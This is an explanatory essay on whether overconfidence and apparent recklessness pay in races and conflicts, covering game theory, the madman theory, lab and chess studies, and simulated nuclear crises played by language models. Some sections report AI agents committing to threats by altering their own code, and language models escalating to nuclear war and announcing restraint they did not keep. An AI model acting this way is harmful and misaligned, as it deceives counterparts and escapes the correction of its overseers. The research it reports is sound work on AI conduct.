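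Suppose that n teams choose their safety without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

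s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take more risks if they are more hostile, if there are more of them, or if capability matters less compared with cutting corners.

If two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 are completely safe, each succeeds half the time. If one team lowers its safety to 0.82, it finishes first two times in three. It now causes some disasters, but its chance of success still rises from 50% to 54%, while its rival's falls to 33%. The rival has the same reason to cut safety, and at the equilibrium both teams choose a safety of 0.5. Each still finishes first half the time but succeeds only 25% of the time, because half of all races end in disaster.

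More knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs to cut safety only when the runner-up is close behind. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases.

| Teams, μ and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
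|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows at least its own capability, the most capable team always wins in equilibrium. Skipping precautions therefore doesn't change who wins, though a team that stopped doing so while its rivals continued could lose its place. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust between teams or merging them, and by favouring technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time.

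The teams in this model maximise their average payoff and don't seek risk for its own sake. Hostility makes them reckless because it makes second place worse for them. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, which won't be true where precautions prevent mistakes that would delay it. Because a disaster is equally bad for everyone, a cautious team gains little by dropping out. In Johnson and Fowler's model, a timid individual among overconfident ones could at least avoid the harm of fighting by leaving it to them.

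## What does a rival gain by being seen as reckless?

An opponent who expects a rival to fight whatever the odds may prefer to give way. A reckless rival can then gain even if fighting would ruin him, but only if others know he is reckless. In Johnson and Fowler's model, by contrast, overconfident individuals gained even though nobody could see their confidence.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. Both would rather lose than crash. If one of them pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window, the other has to swerve, because only he can now prevent the crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen.

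In the simple crisis game from the discussion of brinkmanship, a state gains 10 if it prevails, loses 10 if it gives way to a firm rival, and loses 100 if both stand firm. In equilibrium, each state stands firm 10% of the time and averages −1. If one state then acquires a leader who always stands firm, and the rival knows this, the rival can only choose between losing 10 and losing 100. It yields, and the leader's state gains 10 in every crisis. If the rival doesn't know and carries on as before, the leader's state gains 10 in nine crises out of ten and loses 100 in the tenth. It still averages −1, so the leader's recklessness gains it nothing unless the rival knows about it.

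The rival does better to yield once it thinks the chance that the leader will stand firm is above 10%. If each side lost only 20 in a collision, the chance would have to be above 50%. The worse the collision, the less reckless a leader needs to seem. A sane leader with a reputation for recklessness would do just as well as a reckless one.

### Commitment and emotion

Thomas Schelling worked out the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer often gains by giving up his freedom to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The enemy then knows that the army must fight or surrender. This works only if the enemy learns of the burnt bridge in time to change its plans and believes the army has no other way to retreat.

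The economist Robert Frank applied this to emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In his example, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase, and the man would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. If the thief expects the man to weigh the costs, he steals it. If he expects the man to be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and the man keeps his briefcase without losing the $300. Frank argues that emotions can work this way because they show in the face and voice and are hard to fake.

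A false belief can commit a leader to a fight just as a temper can. If he is certain of victory, he has no reason to retreat, so he doesn't need to cut off his own retreat to make his threats credible. But both traits help only if opponents can tell them from a bluff. If bluffers can look just as angry or certain, opponents will start to test everyone, and the leader who really can't back down will suffer most from the tests.

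### Why a small distortion can pay

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 120 minus the total quantity they produce, and production costs nothing. If both understand the market, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. Then one firm hires a manager who believes he can get 30 more for each unit than he really can. He produces 60, and the other firm, which knows about his mistake and expects this, cuts its output to 30 to protect the price. The price still falls from 40 to 30, but the overconfident firm earns 1,800 and its rival 900.

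| | Rival accurate | Rival overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate firm | 1,600 | 900 |
| Overconfident firm | 1,800 | 1,000 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more with the overconfident manager. If both firms hire one, each earns 1,000 instead of 1,600.

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found the same pattern in a model of two traders with private information about an asset. The overconfident trader thinks his information is more precise than it is (the error that Moore and Healy call overprecision), so he trades more. His rival knows this and trades less, to avoid moving the price too far. The overconfident trader can then earn more than his rational rival, and more than he would have earned by being rational. Under some conditions, two investment funds face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers, although both would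 be better off if neither did.

Laboratory evidence for this mechanism is weak. In the experimental markets of *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, overconfidence raised experienced traders' profits in some settings but lowered them in one where traders were unsure how precise their information was. Kyle and Wang's explanation also requires more overconfident traders to trade more, but in these experiments they did not.

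Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved a much more general result in *What to maximize if you must*. They define a "disposition" as a consistent difference between what a player tries to achieve and what actually benefits him, such as altruism, spite, concern for status or overconfidence. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of disposition, a player gains from having some amount of it if his opponent can see it.

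A small distortion barely lowers a player's payoff directly, while the opponent's reaction to it usually raises that payoff. In the example of the two firms, a firm that produces 41 instead of 40 earns 1,599 if its rival doesn't react. It loses only 1 because 40 was its best choice, and profit hardly changes near the best choice. But if the rival anticipates the higher output, it cuts its own to 39.5, which adds about 20 to the first firm's profit.

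Heifetz and colleagues also proved that competition will not eliminate such dispositions. If players with higher actual payoffs become more common, the population never settles into one where everyone maximises their own payoff. The result requires only that successful players' dispositions spread, whether by inheritance, by imitation or because those players take part in more interactions. It also applies to delegates, so a player can almost always gain by appointing someone with different goals to play for them.

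### What the result leaves open

By the theorem, some amount of a disposition helps a player, but the amount can be negative, so the helpful disposition need not be recklessness. For instance, if a little altruism helps a player, a little spite will hurt him. In a contest of effort, a player may benefit from being timid. Suppose two players compete in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs the weaker player 50% more than it costs the stronger one. Normally the weaker player puts in 16 against the stronger player's 24 and gains 16 on average. If the stronger player knows that the weaker one will put in only 12, she cuts her effort to about 23, and he gains 16.6. If she knows that he will put in 20, she raises her effort slightly, and he gains only 14.7.

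The theorem has rare exceptions, and one is economists' standard model of a fight between two equals, the Tullock contest. If each player puts in 25 units of effort and one raises his to 26, the other's best reply stays almost exactly at 25. A small distortion therefore doesn't prompt a helpful reaction from the rival, which fits Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's finding that overconfidence never helps a player beat an equal.

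Heifetz and colleagues also assume that players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce. Chicken doesn't qualify, because a driver can only swerve or not. Slightly more boldness may therefore not change his decision. The theorem also leaves out most games that players repeat indefinitely, because these have so many equilibria that nobody can predict which one a small distortion would lead to.

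### When nobody can see

The overconfident manager's advantage disappears if his rival doesn't know about his mistake. The rival still produces 40, he produces 55, and the price falls to 25. He earns 1,375, 225 less than an accurate manager would have earned. His rival also earns less, but competition between many such pairs would favour accurate managers over him.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, individuals, who may each have any goals, meet at random and play a game. If players never see each other's goals, the only lasting outcomes are those in which everyone gets the highest actual payoff they can, given what the others do. Odd goals can survive only if they lead to the same behaviour as ordinary ones. Gannon and Zhang similarly found that hidden overconfidence did no better than accurate belief.

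Dekel and colleagues find that if players always see each other's goals, a lasting outcome must be efficient, giving the players the highest payoff they could reach together. Recklessness therefore doesn't spread in this model. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, ordinary players always betray each other. Newcomers who betray ordinary players but cooperate with their own kind do as well as the rest against ordinary players and better among themselves, so they increase. The two firms ended up with a worse outcome because their managers could differ only in how optimistic they were, so none could be aggressive towards some rivals and friendly towards others.

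Most real rivals are somewhere between these extremes. Heifetz and colleagues studied a case like the two firms' in which each player sees the other's bias with some random error. Biased players still did not die out, as long as the error had a limit, so that a large bias could not be mistaken for none. Biased players also survived when players could not see each other's bias in some meetings, or could spend resources to exaggerate their own. For two firms with nearly identical products and the numbers above, Heifetz and colleagues' formula gives a lasting bias of about 24, with each firm earning about 1,150.

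Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing an opponent's goals perfectly can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise last. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) narrowed this finding by showing that when players get a signal that reveals almost nothing about an opponent's goals, every equilibrium in which any other choice would leave a player worse off remains stable, however often they get the signal. A small chance of seeing a rival's character clearly can therefore matter more than frequent but vague information about it.

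### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Overconfident people might get noticed by being more convincing. In Trivers's theory, people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Someone who believes his own exaggeration is less likely to give himself away, doesn't have to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, and can honestly say that he meant it if others find him out.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 people in total. The participants did a demanding mental task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before any meetings, this half privately rated their performance more highly than the others did. To find out whether confidence helped, the experimenters gave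 participants partly random feedback, so that some became more confident by luck. These people were more persuasive in the meetings.

This is good evidence for both halves of Trivers's claim, because the expectation of having to persuade and the encouraging feedback were both assigned at random. But the listeners had only a few minutes to judge a stranger, while rivals often have years to judge each other and eventually see how a boast turns out.

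Whether people lose standing when their overconfidence is exposed seems to depend on how they showed it. In three studies, Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore (2013) revealed to groups which of their members had overrated themselves, and the groups still viewed those members positively. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2019) compared people who expressed confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner. Both made a better first impression than cautious people. After observers learned how everyone had actually performed, they thought less of those who had made overconfident claims than of the cautious people, but they still preferred those who had only looked confident, whose overconfidence was easier to deny.

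A government's threat is usually a verbal claim that rivals can check. If the government backs down, its next threat will be less convincing. A student who overrates himself in a laboratory group risks little by comparison, so these experiments may overstate the benefits of boldness.

### Leaders whom others think mad

The madman theory holds that leaders can gain from seeming irrational, and political scientists have tested it. Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who both studied nuclear strategy, discussed the idea early in the Cold War, and Ellsberg gave a lecture in 1959 called "The Political Uses of Madness". Richard Nixon adopted it as president, hoping that North Vietnam would think him capable of anything. In February 2019 Donald Trump said that people had called his approach to North Korea "crazy" and claimed that it had brought the country to the bargaining table.

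The political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, was the first to test on a large number of cases whether leaders seen as mad are better at deterring challenges and making opponents give way. She used news reports to measure how mad others thought each leader was. McManus (2021) corrected an error in her measure of military strength, and the correction changed some of the results.

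To study deterrence, she looked at 62,384 cases in which one leader could have started a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) with another in a given year. Other leaders were much more likely to start one against a leader with a strong reputation for madness. If the chance would otherwise be the average 0.7% a year, her estimate implies that a strong reputation raises it to about 6% and a slight one to about 1.1%.

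To study crises, she looked at 759 disputes that had already begun and asked whether the target responded with threats or force of its own. On average, 42% did. Her estimate implies that a challenger's strong reputation for madness would raise a 42% chance of resistance to about 59%, so the reputation would hurt him. When a leader with such a reputation was himself the target, he was less likely to respond, with an implied chance of about 22%. This is surprising for leaders thought to be mad, but many of them may have faced much stronger opponents.

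The deterrence result held in nearly all of the many variations McManus tried. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 cases that most influenced it, and other governments had many reasons to threaten him apart from his supposed madness. But the result also holds when McManus compares leaders only within the same region. The result about threats is weaker. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were the challengers in only about 15 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears when she measures reputation over five or ten years, or when she leaves out quotations from the news reports.

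She did find one group that benefited. Leaders with a slight reputation for madness met less resistance if their country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military strength.

McManus explains the results by the difficulty of promising peace, the second of Fearon's reasons for war. A threat works only if the target expects the leader to attack if it refuses and to leave it alone if it gives in. For example, a state may have to choose between handing over land worth 20 and fighting a war in which it would lose 30. If it trusts the leader to stop there, it hands over the land. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that he will attack anyway, it would lose 35 on average by giving in, so it fights. A reputation for madness makes the leader's threat to attack more believable but his promise of restraint less believable. A weak country's leader is less able to take more later, which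 may explain why a little madness helps him.

McManus (2025) repeated this explanation in the abstract of a talk, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, adding that a very strong reputation does the most harm to promises of peace. Later work using her measure also suggests that other states fear such leaders. A strong reputation for madness makes nonaggression pacts more likely, while a moderate one does not. The effect is smaller for states that are far away or have more allies. A supposed madman gains something from a pact, but his neighbours sign it to protect themselves against him, not to concede what he wants.

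The kind of madness may also matter. McManus's *Four Types of Madness* (2019) distinguishes leaders who calculate rationally but want something extreme from those who don't weigh consequences at all, and madness about a particular issue from madness about everything. In her view, an extreme attachment to one issue is the most useful kind. Rivals can still trust a leader who would risk everything for one province to keep agreements on other issues, but they can't make a deal with a leader who is unpredictable about everything.

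Leaders who are actually mad, and don't just seem it, are likely to make strategic errors, according to a post on a London School of Economics blog, *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*. Real overconfidence is also likely to lead to errors, and it makes a leader bolder even in decisions nobody else sees. A leader therefore gains most from a reputation for recklessness if he knows when to be cautious, but an opponent who suspects this will not be afraid of him.

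### When both sides commit

If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. In the crisis game above, a lone leader known to always stand firm gains 10 per crisis, but two such leaders lose 100 each when they meet. If success makes these leaders more common, their share rises only to about 11%. At that point all leaders, reckless or not, average about −2 per crisis, compared with −1 before any reckless ones appeared. Recklessness spreads further when clashes do less damage, as in Gannon and Zhang's model, where most players end up overconfident.

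The rival who commits first has the advantage, so each side has a reason to hurry and to avoid seeing what the other has done. In a game of chicken, a driver who sees that the other has no steering wheel must swerve, but he can't be intimidated if he has covered his eyes. Hurrying and not looking make it more likely that both sides will commit and collide, and leave them less time to find out whether the prize is worth it.

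The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) raised this problem for AI systems in a post called *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation arose, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will themselves give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done, even if it hasn't yet thought carefully. An AI system might do this more easily than a person, by altering its own code. In his example, two systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

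Critics reply that a sensible agent would not reward such commitments. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, an equal split is fair, and the first has committed to demanding $6. If the second accepts slightly less than five times in six, the first gets slightly less than $5 on average, so an agent that expects this response would do better to ask for half. But if the demand is already fixed, the second agent gets about $3.33 on average instead of the $4 it could have had by giving in. The two may also disagree about what is fair, and the one that demands more may have committed itself to avoid being exploited too. Kokotajlo accepts that truly rational agents would probably handle the problem well, but is less confident about the systems people will actually build.

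A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argued that an agent could avoid the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still thought his proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster, provided both sides had adopted it.

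## How do overconfident people fare in experiments and competitions?

Researchers can measure how much overconfident people win under known rules. They have studied simulated wars, market games, chess and poker, and recently language models playing the leaders of nuclear powers. People who overrate themselves generally attack more, enter more contests and earn less. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, and in most of these games boldness has little chance to help in the ways theorists describe.

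### A war over diamonds

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed the results of 186. Players were matched in pairs. Each led an imaginary country, and the two disputed newly discovered diamond deposits over six rounds. Winners earned $10. Players also predicted their own rank among the 200.

On average, the players predicted they would finish 72nd out of 200, almost 30 places better than the actual average rank of about 100. Johnson and colleagues later reported that the men were overconfident but the women were not.

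Players who attacked had predicted better ranks than players who didn't (p = 0.049). A difference this large would turn up about one time in twenty if confidence had nothing to do with attacking. Predicted rank correlated negatively with actual rank (r = −0.16, p = 0.04), so players who expected a high place tended to finish slightly lower. With a correlation this small, about 45% of the more optimistic half would finish in the top half of the table, against 55% of the less optimistic half. Predictions did not correlate with the players' scores.

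Both p-values are just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested several relationships, including some with sex and testosterone. If no real effects exist, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Even if the results are real, they don't show that confidence made people attack, because players weren't randomly assigned to be more or less confident. Someone who enjoys fighting may both attack and expect to win, and someone who already plans to attack may raise his prediction because he thinks surprise will help him. The players were also new to the game, so they had little basis for their predictions, and their ranks depended partly on whether their opponents were peaceful or violent.

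The design also removed some of the ways confidence might help. The players competed over a network, so they probably couldn't see confidence in each other's faces, and the intimidation that Wrangham and Trivers had in mind could hardly work. But the money should have favoured boldness, because a player who lost an imaginary war only missed a $10 prize, and confident players still gained nothing.

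Johnson and colleagues also found a link between narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and unprovoked attack. But a narcissist may attack because he wants to dominate, even if he doesn't overestimate his chances of winning.

McDermott, Johnson and colleagues (2007) found in *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* that men attacked much more than women and were more likely to lose their fights. People with more testosterone were more aggressive, but men had about five times as much as women, so the researchers could hardly separate its effect from other differences between the sexes. The study had 186 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same number as the earlier analysis. The two papers therefore probably describe the same players, and the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

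The men may have won more diamonds overall despite winning a smaller share of their fights, like the bold state that fought for all ten prizes. To judge whether their aggression benefited them, one would have to compare their total winnings with women's.

### Confidence in invented crises

Johnson and colleagues worried that people playing a war game might just be trying to win, and might choose differently in a situation that resembled real politics. For *Dead Certain*, they asked 130 men at a Californian university to act as US president and respond to an airliner hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a coup that officers in a Latin American country were planning against its socialist leader. After each choice, the men rated its chance of success from 0 to 10. The instructions stressed that there was no right answer.

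The men chose to negotiate 56% of the time, to attack 34% and to concede 10%. The more confident men tended to choose more aggressive options (Kendall's tau = 0.19, p = 0.006). When two men differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one was the more aggressive roughly six times in ten. The link was weaker in the hostage crisis, where it could easily have been due to chance.

Only confidence in the particular policy was associated with aggression. Men who scored high on a personality test of general optimism, the kind of cheerful outlook that Taylor and Brown associated with mental health, were no more likely than others to send in troops.

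Political views predicted aggression better than confidence did. More conservative men tended to be more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.31. Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, and this difference explained much of the overall link between confidence and aggression. Within each party the link almost disappeared, although it was fairly strong among independents. Confidence still predicted aggression when the researchers controlled for ideology, but only marginally when they controlled for party.

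The choice to attack may also explain the confidence, rather than the other way round. Attacking brings losses, so a sensible president would attack only if he thought it very likely to work, but he might negotiate even with poor prospects. Johnson and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, partly because Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats even when both chose the same option. But none of those differences was statistically significant, and a gap between the parties doesn't rule out that men of either party wanted better odds before they would attack. These data therefore can't distinguish a careful man who attacks only when he is sure from a reckless one who is always sure.

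Since the crises were imaginary, nobody could find out whose policy would have worked. Johnson and colleagues describe an older study of real officials by Lloyd Etheredge, who found that senior American diplomats who dominated their subordinates and families were more likely to endorse threats or force in 49 past crises. He could predict an official's preference from this one trait with more than 75% accuracy. Dominant people do seem to give more warlike advice, but his study couldn't show whether the advice was good either.

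### Entering too many contests

Economists have measured how much money people lose through overconfidence. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out got nothing.

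Suppose there is room for four. The table shows how entrants fare as a group.

| Entrants | Total profit | Average per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $50 | $12.50 |
| 6 | $30 | $5 |
| 9 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 | −$30 | −$2.50 |

In some rounds chance decided the entrants' ranks, and in others their performance in a test of skill did. More players entered when it depended on skill, and entrants earned less as a result. This comparison separates belief from tolerance for risk better than most studies do, because the same people faced the same possible gains and losses in both kinds of round. Someone who merely liked risk would have entered as often when chance decided. (Some people may simply enjoy contests of skill more than lotteries, which would have the same effect.)

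Excess entry was worse when the invitation told volunteers they could earn more if they were good at the subject of the test. Volunteers apparently thought about their own skill and forgot that the others had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. An army makes a similar mistake when it is proud of its training and overlooks that the enemy has been training too.

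The best entrants still made money. With 12 entrants and room for four, the top four share $50 while the other eight lose $10 each. An overconfident person who is among the best does well, and the others' mistakes don't reduce his winnings. In the contests of effort that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris studied, by contrast, five overconfident firms drove each other's profits below zero.

Overly cautious people can miss out on money in this game too, because if six others enter and chance decides the ranks, a seventh entrant can expect to gain about $3. Overconfident entrants would therefore gain if accurate players left places unfilled, as they do from unclaimed prizes in Johnson and Fowler's model. But Camerer and Lovallo's players left too few places unfilled for this to happen when they thought skill would decide the ranks.

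Men who set unrealistically high expectations for their own performance also earned less in an experiment by the economists Patricio Dalton and Sayantan Ghosal, *Self-Confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* (2018). But they had no rivals, and the experiment paid them for judging their own performance honestly, so overrating themselves was almost certain to reduce their earnings. Men whose finger lengths suggested greater exposure to testosterone before birth were less likely to overrate themselves, which doesn't fit well with the idea that testosterone makes men overconfident.

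Overconfident people have benefited in a few experiments. They earned higher profits in some settings in *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, at least after gaining trading experience. People who became more confident by luck were also more persuasive in short meetings with strangers. Neither situation is much like a fight in which the stronger side takes the prize.

### Years of feedback

Overconfidence in the laboratory may be a beginner's mistake, and people who compete for years may learn how good they are. Tournament chess is a good way to test this because each player has an Elo rating, which goes up after wins and down after losses. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how many points each will score against the other.

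Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had on average almost 19 years of tournament experience. They put their true ability 89 points above their rating on average. By the Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage scores

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−89/400</sup>) ≈ 0.62

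or about five points for every three that his opponent scores. Heck and colleagues put it more strongly, saying that players expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by two to one.

Some of these players may have been right, since ratings lag behind the strength of people who are improving quickly, and the youngest in the survey was five. But a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. A good deal of overconfidence evidently persists despite regular, public and accurate feedback. States in the simulated wars could not learn from defeat. If states resemble chess players, they might still overrate themselves even with that ability.

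Weaker players overrate themselves more than stronger ones. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast their results before a tournament. Both groups expected to do better than they did. The chess players' forecasts were informative, and the stronger players forecast more accurately than the weaker ones. The poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses with an upward bias. *Unskilled and optimistic*, a later study of the same question, describes the weaker players in that experiment as more overconfident than the better ones.

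If weak players are more overconfident, overconfident players will lose more often even if their overconfidence does them no harm. Luck affects poker much more than chess, so poker players find it harder to learn from their results. A government may fight one large war in a generation, against an enemy it has never fought before, so it gets less feedback than chess or poker players do.

How much overconfidence hurts a chess player's results depends on the decision. Suppose a player thinks he is 89 points better than his rating, and an equally rated opponent offers him a draw in an even position. He refuses because he expects to score 0.62 of a point by playing on. He will actually average 0.5, the same as a draw, so refusing only makes his result less certain. If his opponent is 50 points stronger, he will still refuse because he believes he is 39 points ahead. He will then average about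 0.43, so refusing loses him 0.07 of a point.

Chess also offers few prizes that a bold player can take unopposed, because organisers pair the players and each has to win his games. The finding that few overconfident players reached their claimed rating is therefore weak evidence about rivals who gain by choosing whom to challenge. It also doesn't show whether overconfidence helped the players improve, since those who fell short of an inflated claim may still have gained more rating points than equally strong but more realistic players.

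### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games.

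Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and invasion to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000, but the models were shown only descriptions of the actions. Each side also announced what it intended to do, though it didn't have to follow through. Territory then shifted towards the side that chose the higher-scoring action, by more when the gap in scores was larger. A lead of five points ended the game.

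Some scenarios had no stated deadline, but no game ran longer than 40 turns. Others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. The table's win and loss counts exclude the three games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins–losses, no deadline | Average action score | Wins–losses, deadline | Average action score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 187 | 2–4 | 198 |
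| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 78 | 6–2 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 183 | 3–5 | 180 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents took advantage, and it lost. When there was a deadline, it escalated as much as the others and won most of its games.

The average scores don't explain why GPT-5.2 did so much better than Claude in those games, since the two were almost level. Timing seems to have mattered more. A side that is losing just before a deadline has little reason to hold back, and its opponent can't reply to an attack on the last turn. In one game, Claude was almost four points ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. A side that cares only about winning should take this gamble when it is behind.

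The models also forecast each other's next action, so Payne could check whether misjudgement helped. Claude had the best overall record and the most accurate forecasts, with an average error of 85 points and almost no bias. Gemini had the worst record and the largest average error, 149 points. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, and it did so while losing. The style that won without a deadline therefore combined a fairly accurate view of the opponent with a willingness to escalate, which is closer to low risk aversion than to overconfidence.

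Gemini also cultivated a reputation for being unpredictable. Its actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with more than 70% for the other two, and it lost eight of its twelve games. These losses give the madman theory little support, although Gemini's poor forecasts could explain them just as well.

The game's rules explain much of escalation's success. The side that chose the more violent action automatically gained territory, and neither side lost points for ruined cities. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more severe than the player had chosen. Two such accidents turned a choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 won both games. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, such an accident is a disaster for both sides, but in Payne's game, all-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

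The games that models played against themselves show the same problem. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and finished almost level. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Most governments would rather be either side in the first game than the winner of the second.

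Changing a game's rules can change which methods succeed. In *Age of LLM* (2026), another strategy game between language models, all 18 matches under the early rules ended in nuclear victory. Those rules had made conventional conquest harder. After the designers revised them, 28 of the next 36 matches ended in nuclear victory, four in conquest and one in peace. Conquests took about 12 turns on average, compared with 19 for nuclear victories.

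Payne's results also rest on few games. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, but a player with an even chance in each game would do at least that well about one time in five. The attacking side won 10 of 18 games, and luck alone would produce at least 10 wins about two times in five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the reversals under deadlines. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. If deadlines made no difference, its eight wins would be split that way only about 3% of the time. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

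Payne's descriptions of the leaders allow a small test of boldness, though Payne doesn't make the comparison. One leader was cautious and had a moderate tolerance for risk, while the other was unpredictable and had a high tolerance. Payne always made the cautious leader's state the attacker, and it won 10 times in 18. This is weak evidence for caution because the two states also had different armies and nuclear forces, but it doesn't support recklessness either.

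The games can show that a rival known for restraint could invite attack, then win by surprise if it abandons that restraint at the right moment. They can't show how often this happens among people. The models never chose any of the eight actions involving concession or withdrawal, even when they were losing, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders in that crisis. He also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

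Comparing three different models can't isolate the effect of boldness, because the models differ in many other ways, including how well they forecast. An experimenter could instruct the same model to be bold in half its games and cautious in the other half, and vary how damaging a war is. This is harder with people, because few can become overconfident when asked.

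## Do states and leaders who attack readily win more wars?

Political scientists have found that the side that used force first, the initiator, won most wars in the nineteenth century but only about a third after 1945. These win rates don't show whether boldness helps, because initiators choose whom to attack and when. The strongest evidence that boldness helps comes from a comparison of American presidents, but that evidence is more about refusing to back down than about being ready to attack.

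### How often initiators win

Johnson and colleagues introduced their simulated wars with the claim that initiators have lost between a quarter and a half of their wars since 1500, and most of those since 1945. The first part appears to come from *Beginners and Winners* (1994), Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray's study of wars involving great powers since 1495. The second part matches a count by Lindley and Schildkraut in *Is War Rational?* (2006). Using the Correlates of War database, a standard academic list of modern wars, they found that initiators won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, including 43% of the 47 since 1900 and 33% of the 23 since 1945.

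| Period | Wars | Share won by the initiator |
|---|---|---|
| 1815–1899 | 32 | about 73% |
| 1900–1945 | 24 | about 53% |
| 1945–1991 | 23 | 33% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the fall in initiators' win rate since the nineteenth century, but the last figure is based on only 23 wars. If initiators had an even chance of winning each war, they would still do this badly between 5% and 10% of the time.

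Lindley and Schildkraut assume that states start wars intending to win, so they treat an initiator's defeat as a sign of miscalculation. But a leader who judges his odds accurately may still attack when he will probably lose, as the risk-neutral leader in the territorial dispute and the poorest of the three rulers in the model of conquest did. Initiators could therefore have a low win rate because the prizes are large or their alternatives are bad. Still, Lindley and Schildkraut found that states did not start wars less often as their success rate fell, which is easier to explain if leaders were slow to notice the change.

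The win rate also depends on what counts as a war, an initiator and a victory. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started since 1816, while other governments had won about 60%. They argue that elected leaders who lose a war are likely to lose office, so they start only wars they expect to win. On this account, the states with the best record are the most selective, like the cautious state that fought for only two of the ten prizes and won 80% of its fights.

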